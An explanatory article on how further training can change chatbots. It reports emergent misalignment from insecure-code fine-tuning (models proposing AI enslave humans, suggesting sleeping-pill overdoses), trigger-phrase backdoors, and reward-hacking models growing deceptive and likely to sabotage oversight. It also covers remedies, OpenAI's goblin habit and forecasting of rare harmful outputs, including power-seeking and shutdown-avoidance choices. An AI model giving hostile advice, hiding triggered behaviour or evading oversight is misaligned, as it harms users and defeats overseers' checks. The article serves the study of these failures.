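Further training can change a chatbot more than its developer intended, so that it gives unexpected answers to even ordinary questions. Researchers who trained models to write unsafe computer code found that the models then gave violent advice in answer to unrelated questions. After OpenAI rewarded ChatGPT for sounding nerdy, the chatbot began mentioning goblins often.

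Developers first pretrain a chatbot on a huge body of text, then adapt its behaviour in post-training, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a much smaller set of requests paired with example answers, which makes such answers more likely. In reward-based training, or reinforcement learning, a person or program scores the model's own answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Both methods adjust parameters that the model also uses for every other request, so their effects may extend far beyond the examples.

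### Insecure code and hostile answers

Jan Betley and colleagues described the effect of training a model on insecure code in a February 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published an expanded study in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as its training examples had taught it to do, while the original rarely did.

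The model also changed in ways unrelated to code. When the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it proposed that AI should enslave humans, and when they said they were bored, it suggested a large dose of sleeping pills. Researchers call such answers misaligned, meaning roughly that they express hostility to people or encourage harmful or illegal acts. When narrow training leads to such behaviour more widely, Betley and colleagues call it "emergent misalignment".

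About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) gives a rate of 5.9% on a larger set of questions. At that rate, a tester who asked ten questions would have a 54% chance of seeing no misaligned answers, if the answers were independent.

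The effect was also strong in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. It was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked for code. In a talk titled *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans, one of the study's authors, reports a stronger effect in GPT-4.1. He also reports the effect in base models, which have had no post-training, so it does not depend on earlier safety training.

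The researchers varied the training data and compared the results to find out what caused the change. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes most of these comparisons.

| Training data | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the flaws not mentioned | Misaligned about 20% of the time |
| Secure code for the same requests | No misalignment |
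| The same insecure code, which the user requests for teaching | No misalignment |
| Examples of agreeing to harmful requests | Almost no misalignment, but the model accepts harmful requests |
| Insecure code only when the request contains a trigger phrase | Misaligned only when the trigger is present |
| Only 500 different examples of insecure code | Little misalignment |

The teaching condition is the most informative because it changed only the requests and kept the same answers as the main experiment. Learning to write flawed code was therefore not enough to make the model hostile. The trigger condition matters most to testers, who would find nothing unusual unless they happened to use the trigger phrase.

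### The survey of researchers

Betley told Quanta Magazine that the discovery was "totally accidental". The team had been studying whether models can describe tendencies they acquired in training. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model to rate its own alignment out of 100, it answered 40, so they asked it about other subjects.

People who hear about a result often feel that they would have expected it, so the team surveyed researchers before publishing. The researchers rated how surprising each item would be on a long list of possible experiments and results that included the real results. Boing Boing (2025) quotes Evans as saying that the researchers found the real results "highly surprising", especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

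Mixing real and invented results was a good precaution, but a rating of surprise is less informative than a probability. Someone who considers a result highly surprising might have given it a 1% or 10% chance, and only stated probabilities can be scored against what happened. Paul Röttger of the University of Oxford, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI*, says researchers already knew that fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training but did not expect such specific training to change behaviour so generally.

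### A malicious character as the explanation

Evans suggests that a helpful assistant would be unlikely to write the training examples, whereas a malicious one would be more likely to, so each training step makes the model slightly more malicious. An invented calculation shows the logic. Suppose a model acts as a malicious character with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and as a helpful one otherwise. The malicious character hides a flaw in its code 90% of the time, and the helpful one does so 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each flawed example changes the odds of the malicious character as follows:

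new odds = old odds × (chance of the example from a malicious character / chance from a helpful one)

The first example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 90, which raises its probability from 0.1% to about 8%, and a second raises it to 89%. But if the user asks for flawed code for a class, both characters supply it equally often, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Training does not literally apply Bayes' rule, and in Evans's measurements misaligned answers became more common only gradually. The calculation still shows why the same code could have different effects in the two conditions.

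The models became malicious in general, although being malicious only about code would have fitted the training examples equally well. Evans attributes this to the data having no examples of good behaviour on other subjects to prevent the wider change. The models still gave more misaligned answers to questions in the format of the coding tasks, so the change was partly specific to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks these activations down into a few active features out of 2.1 million. Many features match a recognisable theme. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance,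 which also made it broadly misaligned. They then picked 1,000 features that had become more active, and added or subtracted them while a model was answering.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on pretraining texts that quoted morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

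The researchers selected these features because they could produce misaligned answers, so that ability is weak evidence on its own. The same features also worked in models trained on different kinds of bad advice, which is more convincing. In addition, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the 100 whose activity rose most on the training examples, a ranking that did not use the misalignment test.

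Reward-based training also caused misalignment when Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers. A score contains much less information than a written example, so the researchers suspect the training drew on a character the model already had. One version, trained without safety data and rewarded for insecure code, referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

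Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Adding single features to aligned models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that models learn such characters in pretraining, but it does not show that removing the stories would prevent emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, reports that emergent misalignment was very sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and that analyses of the models' internals gave only limited evidence of a stable signature.

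### When the effect appears

Later studies disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly in model families with more than 200 billion parameters. But Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and others in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Turner's group trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and tips for extreme sports, which had a stronger effect than insecure code. Model size therefore doesn't reliably predict emergent misalignment unless the training data is also known.

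The share of bad examples matters too. Wang and colleagues used 6,000 examples each time and varied how many were bad. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% was bad. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5%, or 300 examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. Monitoring this feature could therefore give an earlier warning than testing the model with questions, at least for a kind of misbehaviour that researchers have already studied.

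*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models on 13 datasets and found that models with the same rate of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions could misbehave in different ways. The paper also distinguishes misalignment from loss of ability, since a model that has become incompetent may give harmful advice without any hostility.

Röttger argues that emergent misalignment will rarely happen by accident, because harmless fine-tuning data almost never produced it in the *Nature* study. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists later work in which harmless or seemingly unrelated data did produce it. Bad data can also enter training unnoticed, and Wang and colleagues point out that a faulty reward may favour wrong answers that nobody detects. When they trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored 0% on their main misalignment test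 but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Attempts at prevention

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Smaller training steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment. However, Evans had found that models trained on insecure code began to differ very early from those trained on secure code, which suggests that stopping early may leave a small change that ordinary tests do not detect.

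Another method follows from the teaching condition. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues added an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to every training example. They put it in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's request. Developers leave the instruction out when the model is in use. In the invented calculation, a helpful character would now also write the flawed code, so the examples are only weak evidence of which character is writing. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) notes that this method requires only a description of the unwanted behaviour, without labels to mark the bad examples.

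The method has a drawback. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence that a fixed prompt can make both wanted and unwanted behaviour depend on features of that prompt. The unwanted behaviour could then return when a user writes something similar, much as it did with the trigger phrase. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a small set of extra parameters that supply the unwanted behaviour during training. The basic version strongly suppressed that behaviour but also lost more of what the developers wanted to teach.

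Changing the text about AI in a model's pretraining data has not prevented harmful fine-tuning from making it misaligned. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. One of the models had behaved much better before fine-tuning because its pretraining had emphasised aligned AI.

A little further training can greatly reduce misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 35 training steps on secure code reduced GPT-4o's misaligned answers to 0.1%, and 35 steps on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* also reported quick recoveries but traced them largely to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A quick repair may therefore depend on superficial features of the data and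 leave the model easy to misalign again.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

Betley and colleagues chose flawed training data on purpose, but OpenAI was trying to make ChatGPT more pleasant to use when it accidentally trained the model to use metaphors about goblins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains that users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for playful enthusiasm about knowledge and science. During reinforcement learning, a reward meant to encourage this style also tended to give higher scores to answers with these metaphors.

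The first clear sign that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins more often came in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming.

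OpenAI's usual tests had missed the change because no test score fell and no training measurement jumped. An answer that mentions a "little goblin" can still be correct, and someone who reads it alone may find it charming. The habit becomes a problem only when it recurs across many answers, and a test that grades each answer separately would not normally count how often the word appears. The reward could not reveal the problem either, because it scored answers higher for mentioning goblins.

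Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked where they came from. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 27 times its share of responses. The other 97.5% of responses contained 33.3% of the mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without that personality.

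To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward stood out because it favoured the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but when OpenAI tracked the mentions during training, it found that mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

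The habit could also spread through reused data. Developers often use a model's own answers as examples in later fine-tuning, so a habit that earned high rewards can end up among the examples and become more frequent. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of these were legitimate. The company does not estimate how much of the spread came from reused data and how much directly from the reward training.

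OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Its released version never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore instructed Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the same prompt.

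### Why some habits stay put and others spread

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the goblins in two small open models. They fine-tuned each model to mention goblins under one of 15 system prompts and then tested it under the others. They did the same with three other behaviours, including flattery and cheating on coding tasks, which made 120 fine-tuned models in all. They measured how narrowly a behaviour stayed with its training prompt by

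narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Habits that models learned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, but those learned under some more unusual prompts mostly appeared only with those prompts. The experiment did not use the models' own goblin answers in later training, so a habit can spread without the feedback loop that OpenAI describes.

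Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt, so training under a prompt that evokes a similar character changes its behaviour under every prompt too. To test this, they compared the model's activations under each prompt with those under its default settings before any fine-tuning. The larger the difference, the more a habit trained under that prompt stayed confined to it, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. They also trained a model to give the same answers under one prompt as it did by default on ordinary web text. Habits they later taught under that prompt spread more widely, which is better evidence of a cause than the correlation.

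They also developed a penalty that keeps the model's default behaviour close to what it was before training. After reward training without the penalty, the model cheated 42–55% of the time, but with it the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested. The model still kept the accuracy it gained from training.

### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

| | Insecure code | Goblins |
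|---|---|---|
| What the training encouraged | Code with flaws that the answer did not mention | A playful, nerdy style, and creature metaphors by accident |
| What spread | Hostility and harmful advice on unrelated subjects | The same metaphors, in answers without the Nerdy prompt |
| What first drew attention | The model's low rating of its own alignment | Complaints and a researcher who had noticed the word |
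| How researchers found the cause | By changing one part of the training data at a time | By comparing rewards for answers with and without the words |

The goblins were easier to predict in principle, because the reward directly favoured the behaviour that spread. OpenAI could have compared high-scoring and low-scoring answers before training and listed the words more common in the high-scoring ones. But a reward for a nerdy style should favour many unusual words, and somebody would have had to recognise "goblin" as the one that would become a nuisance. Such a list would not have helped with the insecure code, because the training answers contained no hostility.

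Researchers proposed the malicious-character explanation after seeing the result, and it can be too easy to find an explanation that fits a known result. If the fine-tuned models had become careless instead of hostile, researchers could have proposed a careless character. The explanation gains support from results it implies that researchers saw only after proposing it, such as the success of prompts that give a helpful assistant a reason to write bad code.

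In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested prediction more directly. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase a given fault, such as flattery or deception. The questions covered 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults. The researchers fine-tuned the models to find the answers, then tested forecasters on models and datasets they had set aside.

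Leading language models did poorly when asked directly for a probability, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Chen and colleagues' system, which had an AUC of 0.80, uses a language model to read the dataset and rate how strongly and broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A logistic regression then combines these ratings with how often the fault appeared in earlier training runs and how often the target model showed it before fine-tuning. The system's Brier score was 0.134. The fault increased in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who gave 22% every time would have had a worse score of about 0.17.

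By September 2026, a forecaster with records of many similar experiments could therefore partly predict what had seemed highly surprising in early 2025. The forecasts apply to fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and the researchers measured the faults with multiple-choice questions. When they used the system to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data, the fine-tuned models usually did better on those questions, but a test with open-ended conversations showed no clear benefit.

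Someone also has to name the fault before the forecaster can predict it, and nobody at OpenAI would have thought to ask about goblins. Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting whether a dataset will cause any misbehaviour at all, and testing this by leaving some faults out of the forecaster's training. That might catch an unfamiliar form of hostility, but would probably still miss a harmless-looking turn of phrase.

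## Forecasting a larger model, or a rare output, from small tests

Chen and colleagues' forecaster could draw on the results of many similar training runs. A company about to train its largest model has no runs of that size to learn from, so it trains much smaller models first and extrapolates. Forecasting rare outputs poses a similar problem, because a developer may test a chatbot on a few thousand requests before release, but users may then send it hundreds of millions. Both forecasts assume that a pattern in the small tests continues far beyond them.

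### Loss as a power law

Pretraining loss measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 20% after reading "I really like", the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average penalty per token over a long text. Forecasts of validity are scored with the same log loss. A loss of 3 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 1.5 means about 22%.

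Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly as developers increase the computing power, the data or the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the loss by about 11%. This is a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Later versions usually add a floor:

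L(C) = c + a × C^(−b)

Here C is computing power and c is the loss that would remain no matter how large C became. Developers choose a, b and c to fit the small runs. In a hypothetical example, three test models use 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power.

| Computing power | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 1.28 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.52 | 0.52 |

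The loss falls from 3.00 to 2.60 to 2.28 across three test models, each a tenfold step from the last. The second drop is 0.8 times the first, so if the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by a constant factor at each step, that factor is 0.8. The first drop, 0.40, is then a fifth of the part above the floor, which therefore starts at 2.00 and leaves a floor of 1.00. The planned model is four more tenfold steps away, so its forecast loss is 1 + 1.28 × 0.8⁴ = 1.52. If the third loss had been 2.29 instead of 2.28, the same calculation would have given 1.61. Three test models are too few for a forecast over this distance because such a small error changes the result so much.

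The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used a formula of this kind to forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and it was very accurate.

The company also forecast part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. It fitted a power law to the average of −log(pass rate), using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

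In one example from a task called hindsight neglect, someone takes a bet with terrible odds and happens to win, and the model must say whether taking the bet was the right decision. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this task, but GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than they did.

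### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. On one arithmetic test, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

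Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how the answers were scored. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. Neither gives credit for getting closer to the right answer.

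If a task has 20 independent steps and every step has to be right, the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the power of 20.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Accuracy per step rises steadily from 80% to 95%, while success on the whole task rises from about 1% to 36%. A small test makes the change look even more sudden. On a test of 50 such tasks, a model with 80% accuracy per step has a 56% chance of solving none of them, so it would often appear to lack the ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the improvement became smooth. When they used more test questions, even the smaller models did better than chance.

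Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. They noted that loss on some tasks improved in small models whose scores were still at chance, but they thought the scoring method could not explain every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) later supported this view in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with scores that gave partial credit.

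The jump still matters even though the other measure improves smoothly. A customer who needs all 20 steps done correctly gets almost nothing from a model that is 80% accurate on each step, and quite a lot from one that is 95% accurate. A forecaster could have predicted the change by extrapolating per-step accuracy, but only after identifying the steps and finding a way to score them separately.

### From loss to a score on a particular task

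Even on multiple-choice tests, where there are no steps to separate, forecasting a score is harder than forecasting loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, but a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the listed wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right option 10% and a tempting wrong option 8%, with the rest spread over other text. A larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The probability of the right option has doubled, but the model now picks the wrong one. A forecaster would have to predict both probabilities, and the one for the wrong option may rise and fall with no clear trend.

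One way around this is to forecast in two stages. For Llama 3, Meta first forecast the loss on the correct answers to a set of science questions, then used results from earlier models to convert that loss into accuracy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the forecast for the largest model was only slightly too low. But success on one test may not carry over to others. Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed published results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that scores followed a predictable trend only 39% of the time. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

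### The faster fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own held-out code. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted the record of pretraining loss with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Anyone who had extended the earlier line through 2026 would have badly underestimated OpenAI's next models.

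Some of the bend may come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's penalties on a file add up to 200. If the file has 250 tokens, the loss is 0.80. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 200 tokens and the total penalty stays the same, the loss rises to 1.00, although the model predicts the file equally well. An uncorrected change could therefore hide progress in the flat part of the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data. The post expresses doubt that this explains the bend.

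Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages and other text for 19 downloadable models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. The three losses were strongly correlated, so the choice of text mattered little for those models. It is not known whether the same is true of OpenAI's models.

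A real acceleration could also have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, only that other explanations should have to beat it. If it is right, the steep line is partly due to catching up, and should flatten once the backlog is used up. If AI systems are speeding up the research itself, the line could stay steep or get steeper. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. Two fitted lines cannot confirm or refute that judgement about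 research.

### What a trend line can foresee when methods change

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 related loss to computing power, for models that all used the same methods. OpenAI's 2026 chart relates loss to dates, so it combines the effects of growth in computing power with those of every change in method. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis. It would show whether OpenAI increased computing power faster or found methods that reach a lower loss with the same computing power.

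A scaling law on its own predicts that loss will fall by less each year if computing power grows at a constant rate. In the invented example, if computing power grows tenfold every year, loss falls by 0.40 in the first year, 0.32 in the second and about 0.26 in the third. For loss to fall faster, computing power must grow more than tenfold a year or methods must improve.

Better methods can greatly reduce the computing power needed to train a model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with publicly known methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, because losses are hard to compare when the training data differ. Better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much computing power, and better model designs and training procedures had the same effect as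 using 3.7 times as much. If the two effects multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about a forty-fourth of the computing power needed in 2019 to reach the same score. A forecast from a curve fitted to the methods of 2019 would not have included this improvement.

Small tests can also understate a method's value. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a technique saves about 10% of the computing power in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company might discard the technique after seeing the small run. If it adopted the technique, its large model would turn out better than forecast.

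Changes made after pretraining do not affect the pretraining loss. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The two models had about equal loss after pretraining, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar record for Anthropic, the company he co-founded. He says that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

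Ivanov estimated how quickly a forecast based on loss goes out of date. He fitted a formula that uses a model's loss and release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the same loss, a model released a year later scored an estimated 6.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that improvement would have happened even if loss had not improved. The estimate comes from only 19 models over 18 months, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' models.

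Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on a measure based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. WeirdML V2 allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The same change in methods can therefore speed up progress on some tests but not others.

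Yudkowsky, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast is a partial exception, since it predicted a coding score directly from computing power. But the HumanEval problems had already been written, and small models could solve some of them. Developers have no scores to extrapolate from for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

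### No failures in 10,000 tests

Unlike a benchmark score, a rare output may never appear in testing. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 tests without a dangerous answer, a rate of 1 in 3,300 is still plausible. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 dangerous answers. To lower the highest plausible rate to 1 in 100 million, a developer would need about 300 million tests without a dangerous answer. These figures assume that the tests are a random sample of what users will ask.

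The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. A count of zero can't distinguish between these possibilities, so a more precise forecast needs other information from the same tests.

### Using the answers that almost went wrong

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each request's chance of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. Because a chatbot draws its words at random, a request that it refuses nearly every time may still produce a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts. The researchers could calculate the chance of one specific harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, without any sampling. To find the chance of any harmful answer, they had to sample many answers to each request, which takes much more computing.

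Most of the risk often comes from a few requests with unusually high elicitation probabilities, so the forecast concentrates on those. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. The method assumes that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = K × n^(−k)

where K and k are positive constants. This is another power law, with the number of requests in place of computing power. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line, which the researchers fit to the ten riskiest requests in the test and then extend.

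In an invented example, the left side shrinks to 0.7 times its size each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

| Number of requests, n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.7 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.8 | 1 in 870 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.7 | 1 in 110 |

A developer who collected one answer to each of 1,000 requests would almost certainly see no failure. But the developer could use the elicitation probabilities to forecast that the worst of 100,000 requests will probably fail about once in 110 attempts.

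Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, at least one such answer is almost certain. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk by combining the measured probabilities with the extrapolated ones.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their method uses only the scores of the riskiest test requests, and they compared it with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test requests.

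The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Some forecasts were far off, however. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were off by at most one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of more than 3,000. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so a forecast could be off by a large factor and still have a small absolute error.

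The results were similar in a more realistic test, in which the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also used system prompts that gave the model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no test prompt had made the model choose the bad option, their forecast of the highest probability of that choice was off by 0.14 on average, only slightly better than the bell-curve forecast, which was off by 0.18. They caution that these answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

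### When use stops resembling the tests

The method assumes that users' requests come from the same distribution as the test requests and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this is false. They suggest building the tests from past use or a small trial release, but attackers change their requests when earlier ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a chatbot as it improves.

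Even without a shift, the ten riskiest requests in a test may reveal little about the extreme tail. The models trained to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase are an example. If one request in a million contains the phrase, a test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly contain none that do. The ten riskiest requests will then follow a pattern unrelated to the trigger, and the forecast would be low but look reliable.

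Forecasts become less certain the further they extrapolate. The experiments extrapolated over at most three powers of ten, because checking a forecast for billions of requests would cost too much. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to that scale, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion spans six powers of ten, twice the distance they checked. In an experiment on choosing which model should write the attacks, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the overestimate grew with the distance extrapolated.

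A developer can instead search for failures, for example by optimising the wording of a request until the model misbehaves. This could find a trigger that random requests would miss. But it may also turn up failures too rare ever to occur in use, or miss common ones because the developer searched in the wrong place. The two approaches depend on different assumptions, so Jones and colleagues recommend using both.

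They also propose continuing the forecast after release. The developer could measure elicitation probabilities on real requests to see how close the model is coming to a failure, and refit the line as those requests change. This would work best when use changes gradually, because the developer needs time to notice new requests and respond before one causes harm.

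## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many of the driverless cars run by Waymo, a division of Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped in the road to wait for human advice. Robotaxis in one city share the same streets, software and support staff, so a single event can affect hundreds of them at once. Forecasts of how often a chatbot will fail, by contrast, usually treat each request as a separate case.

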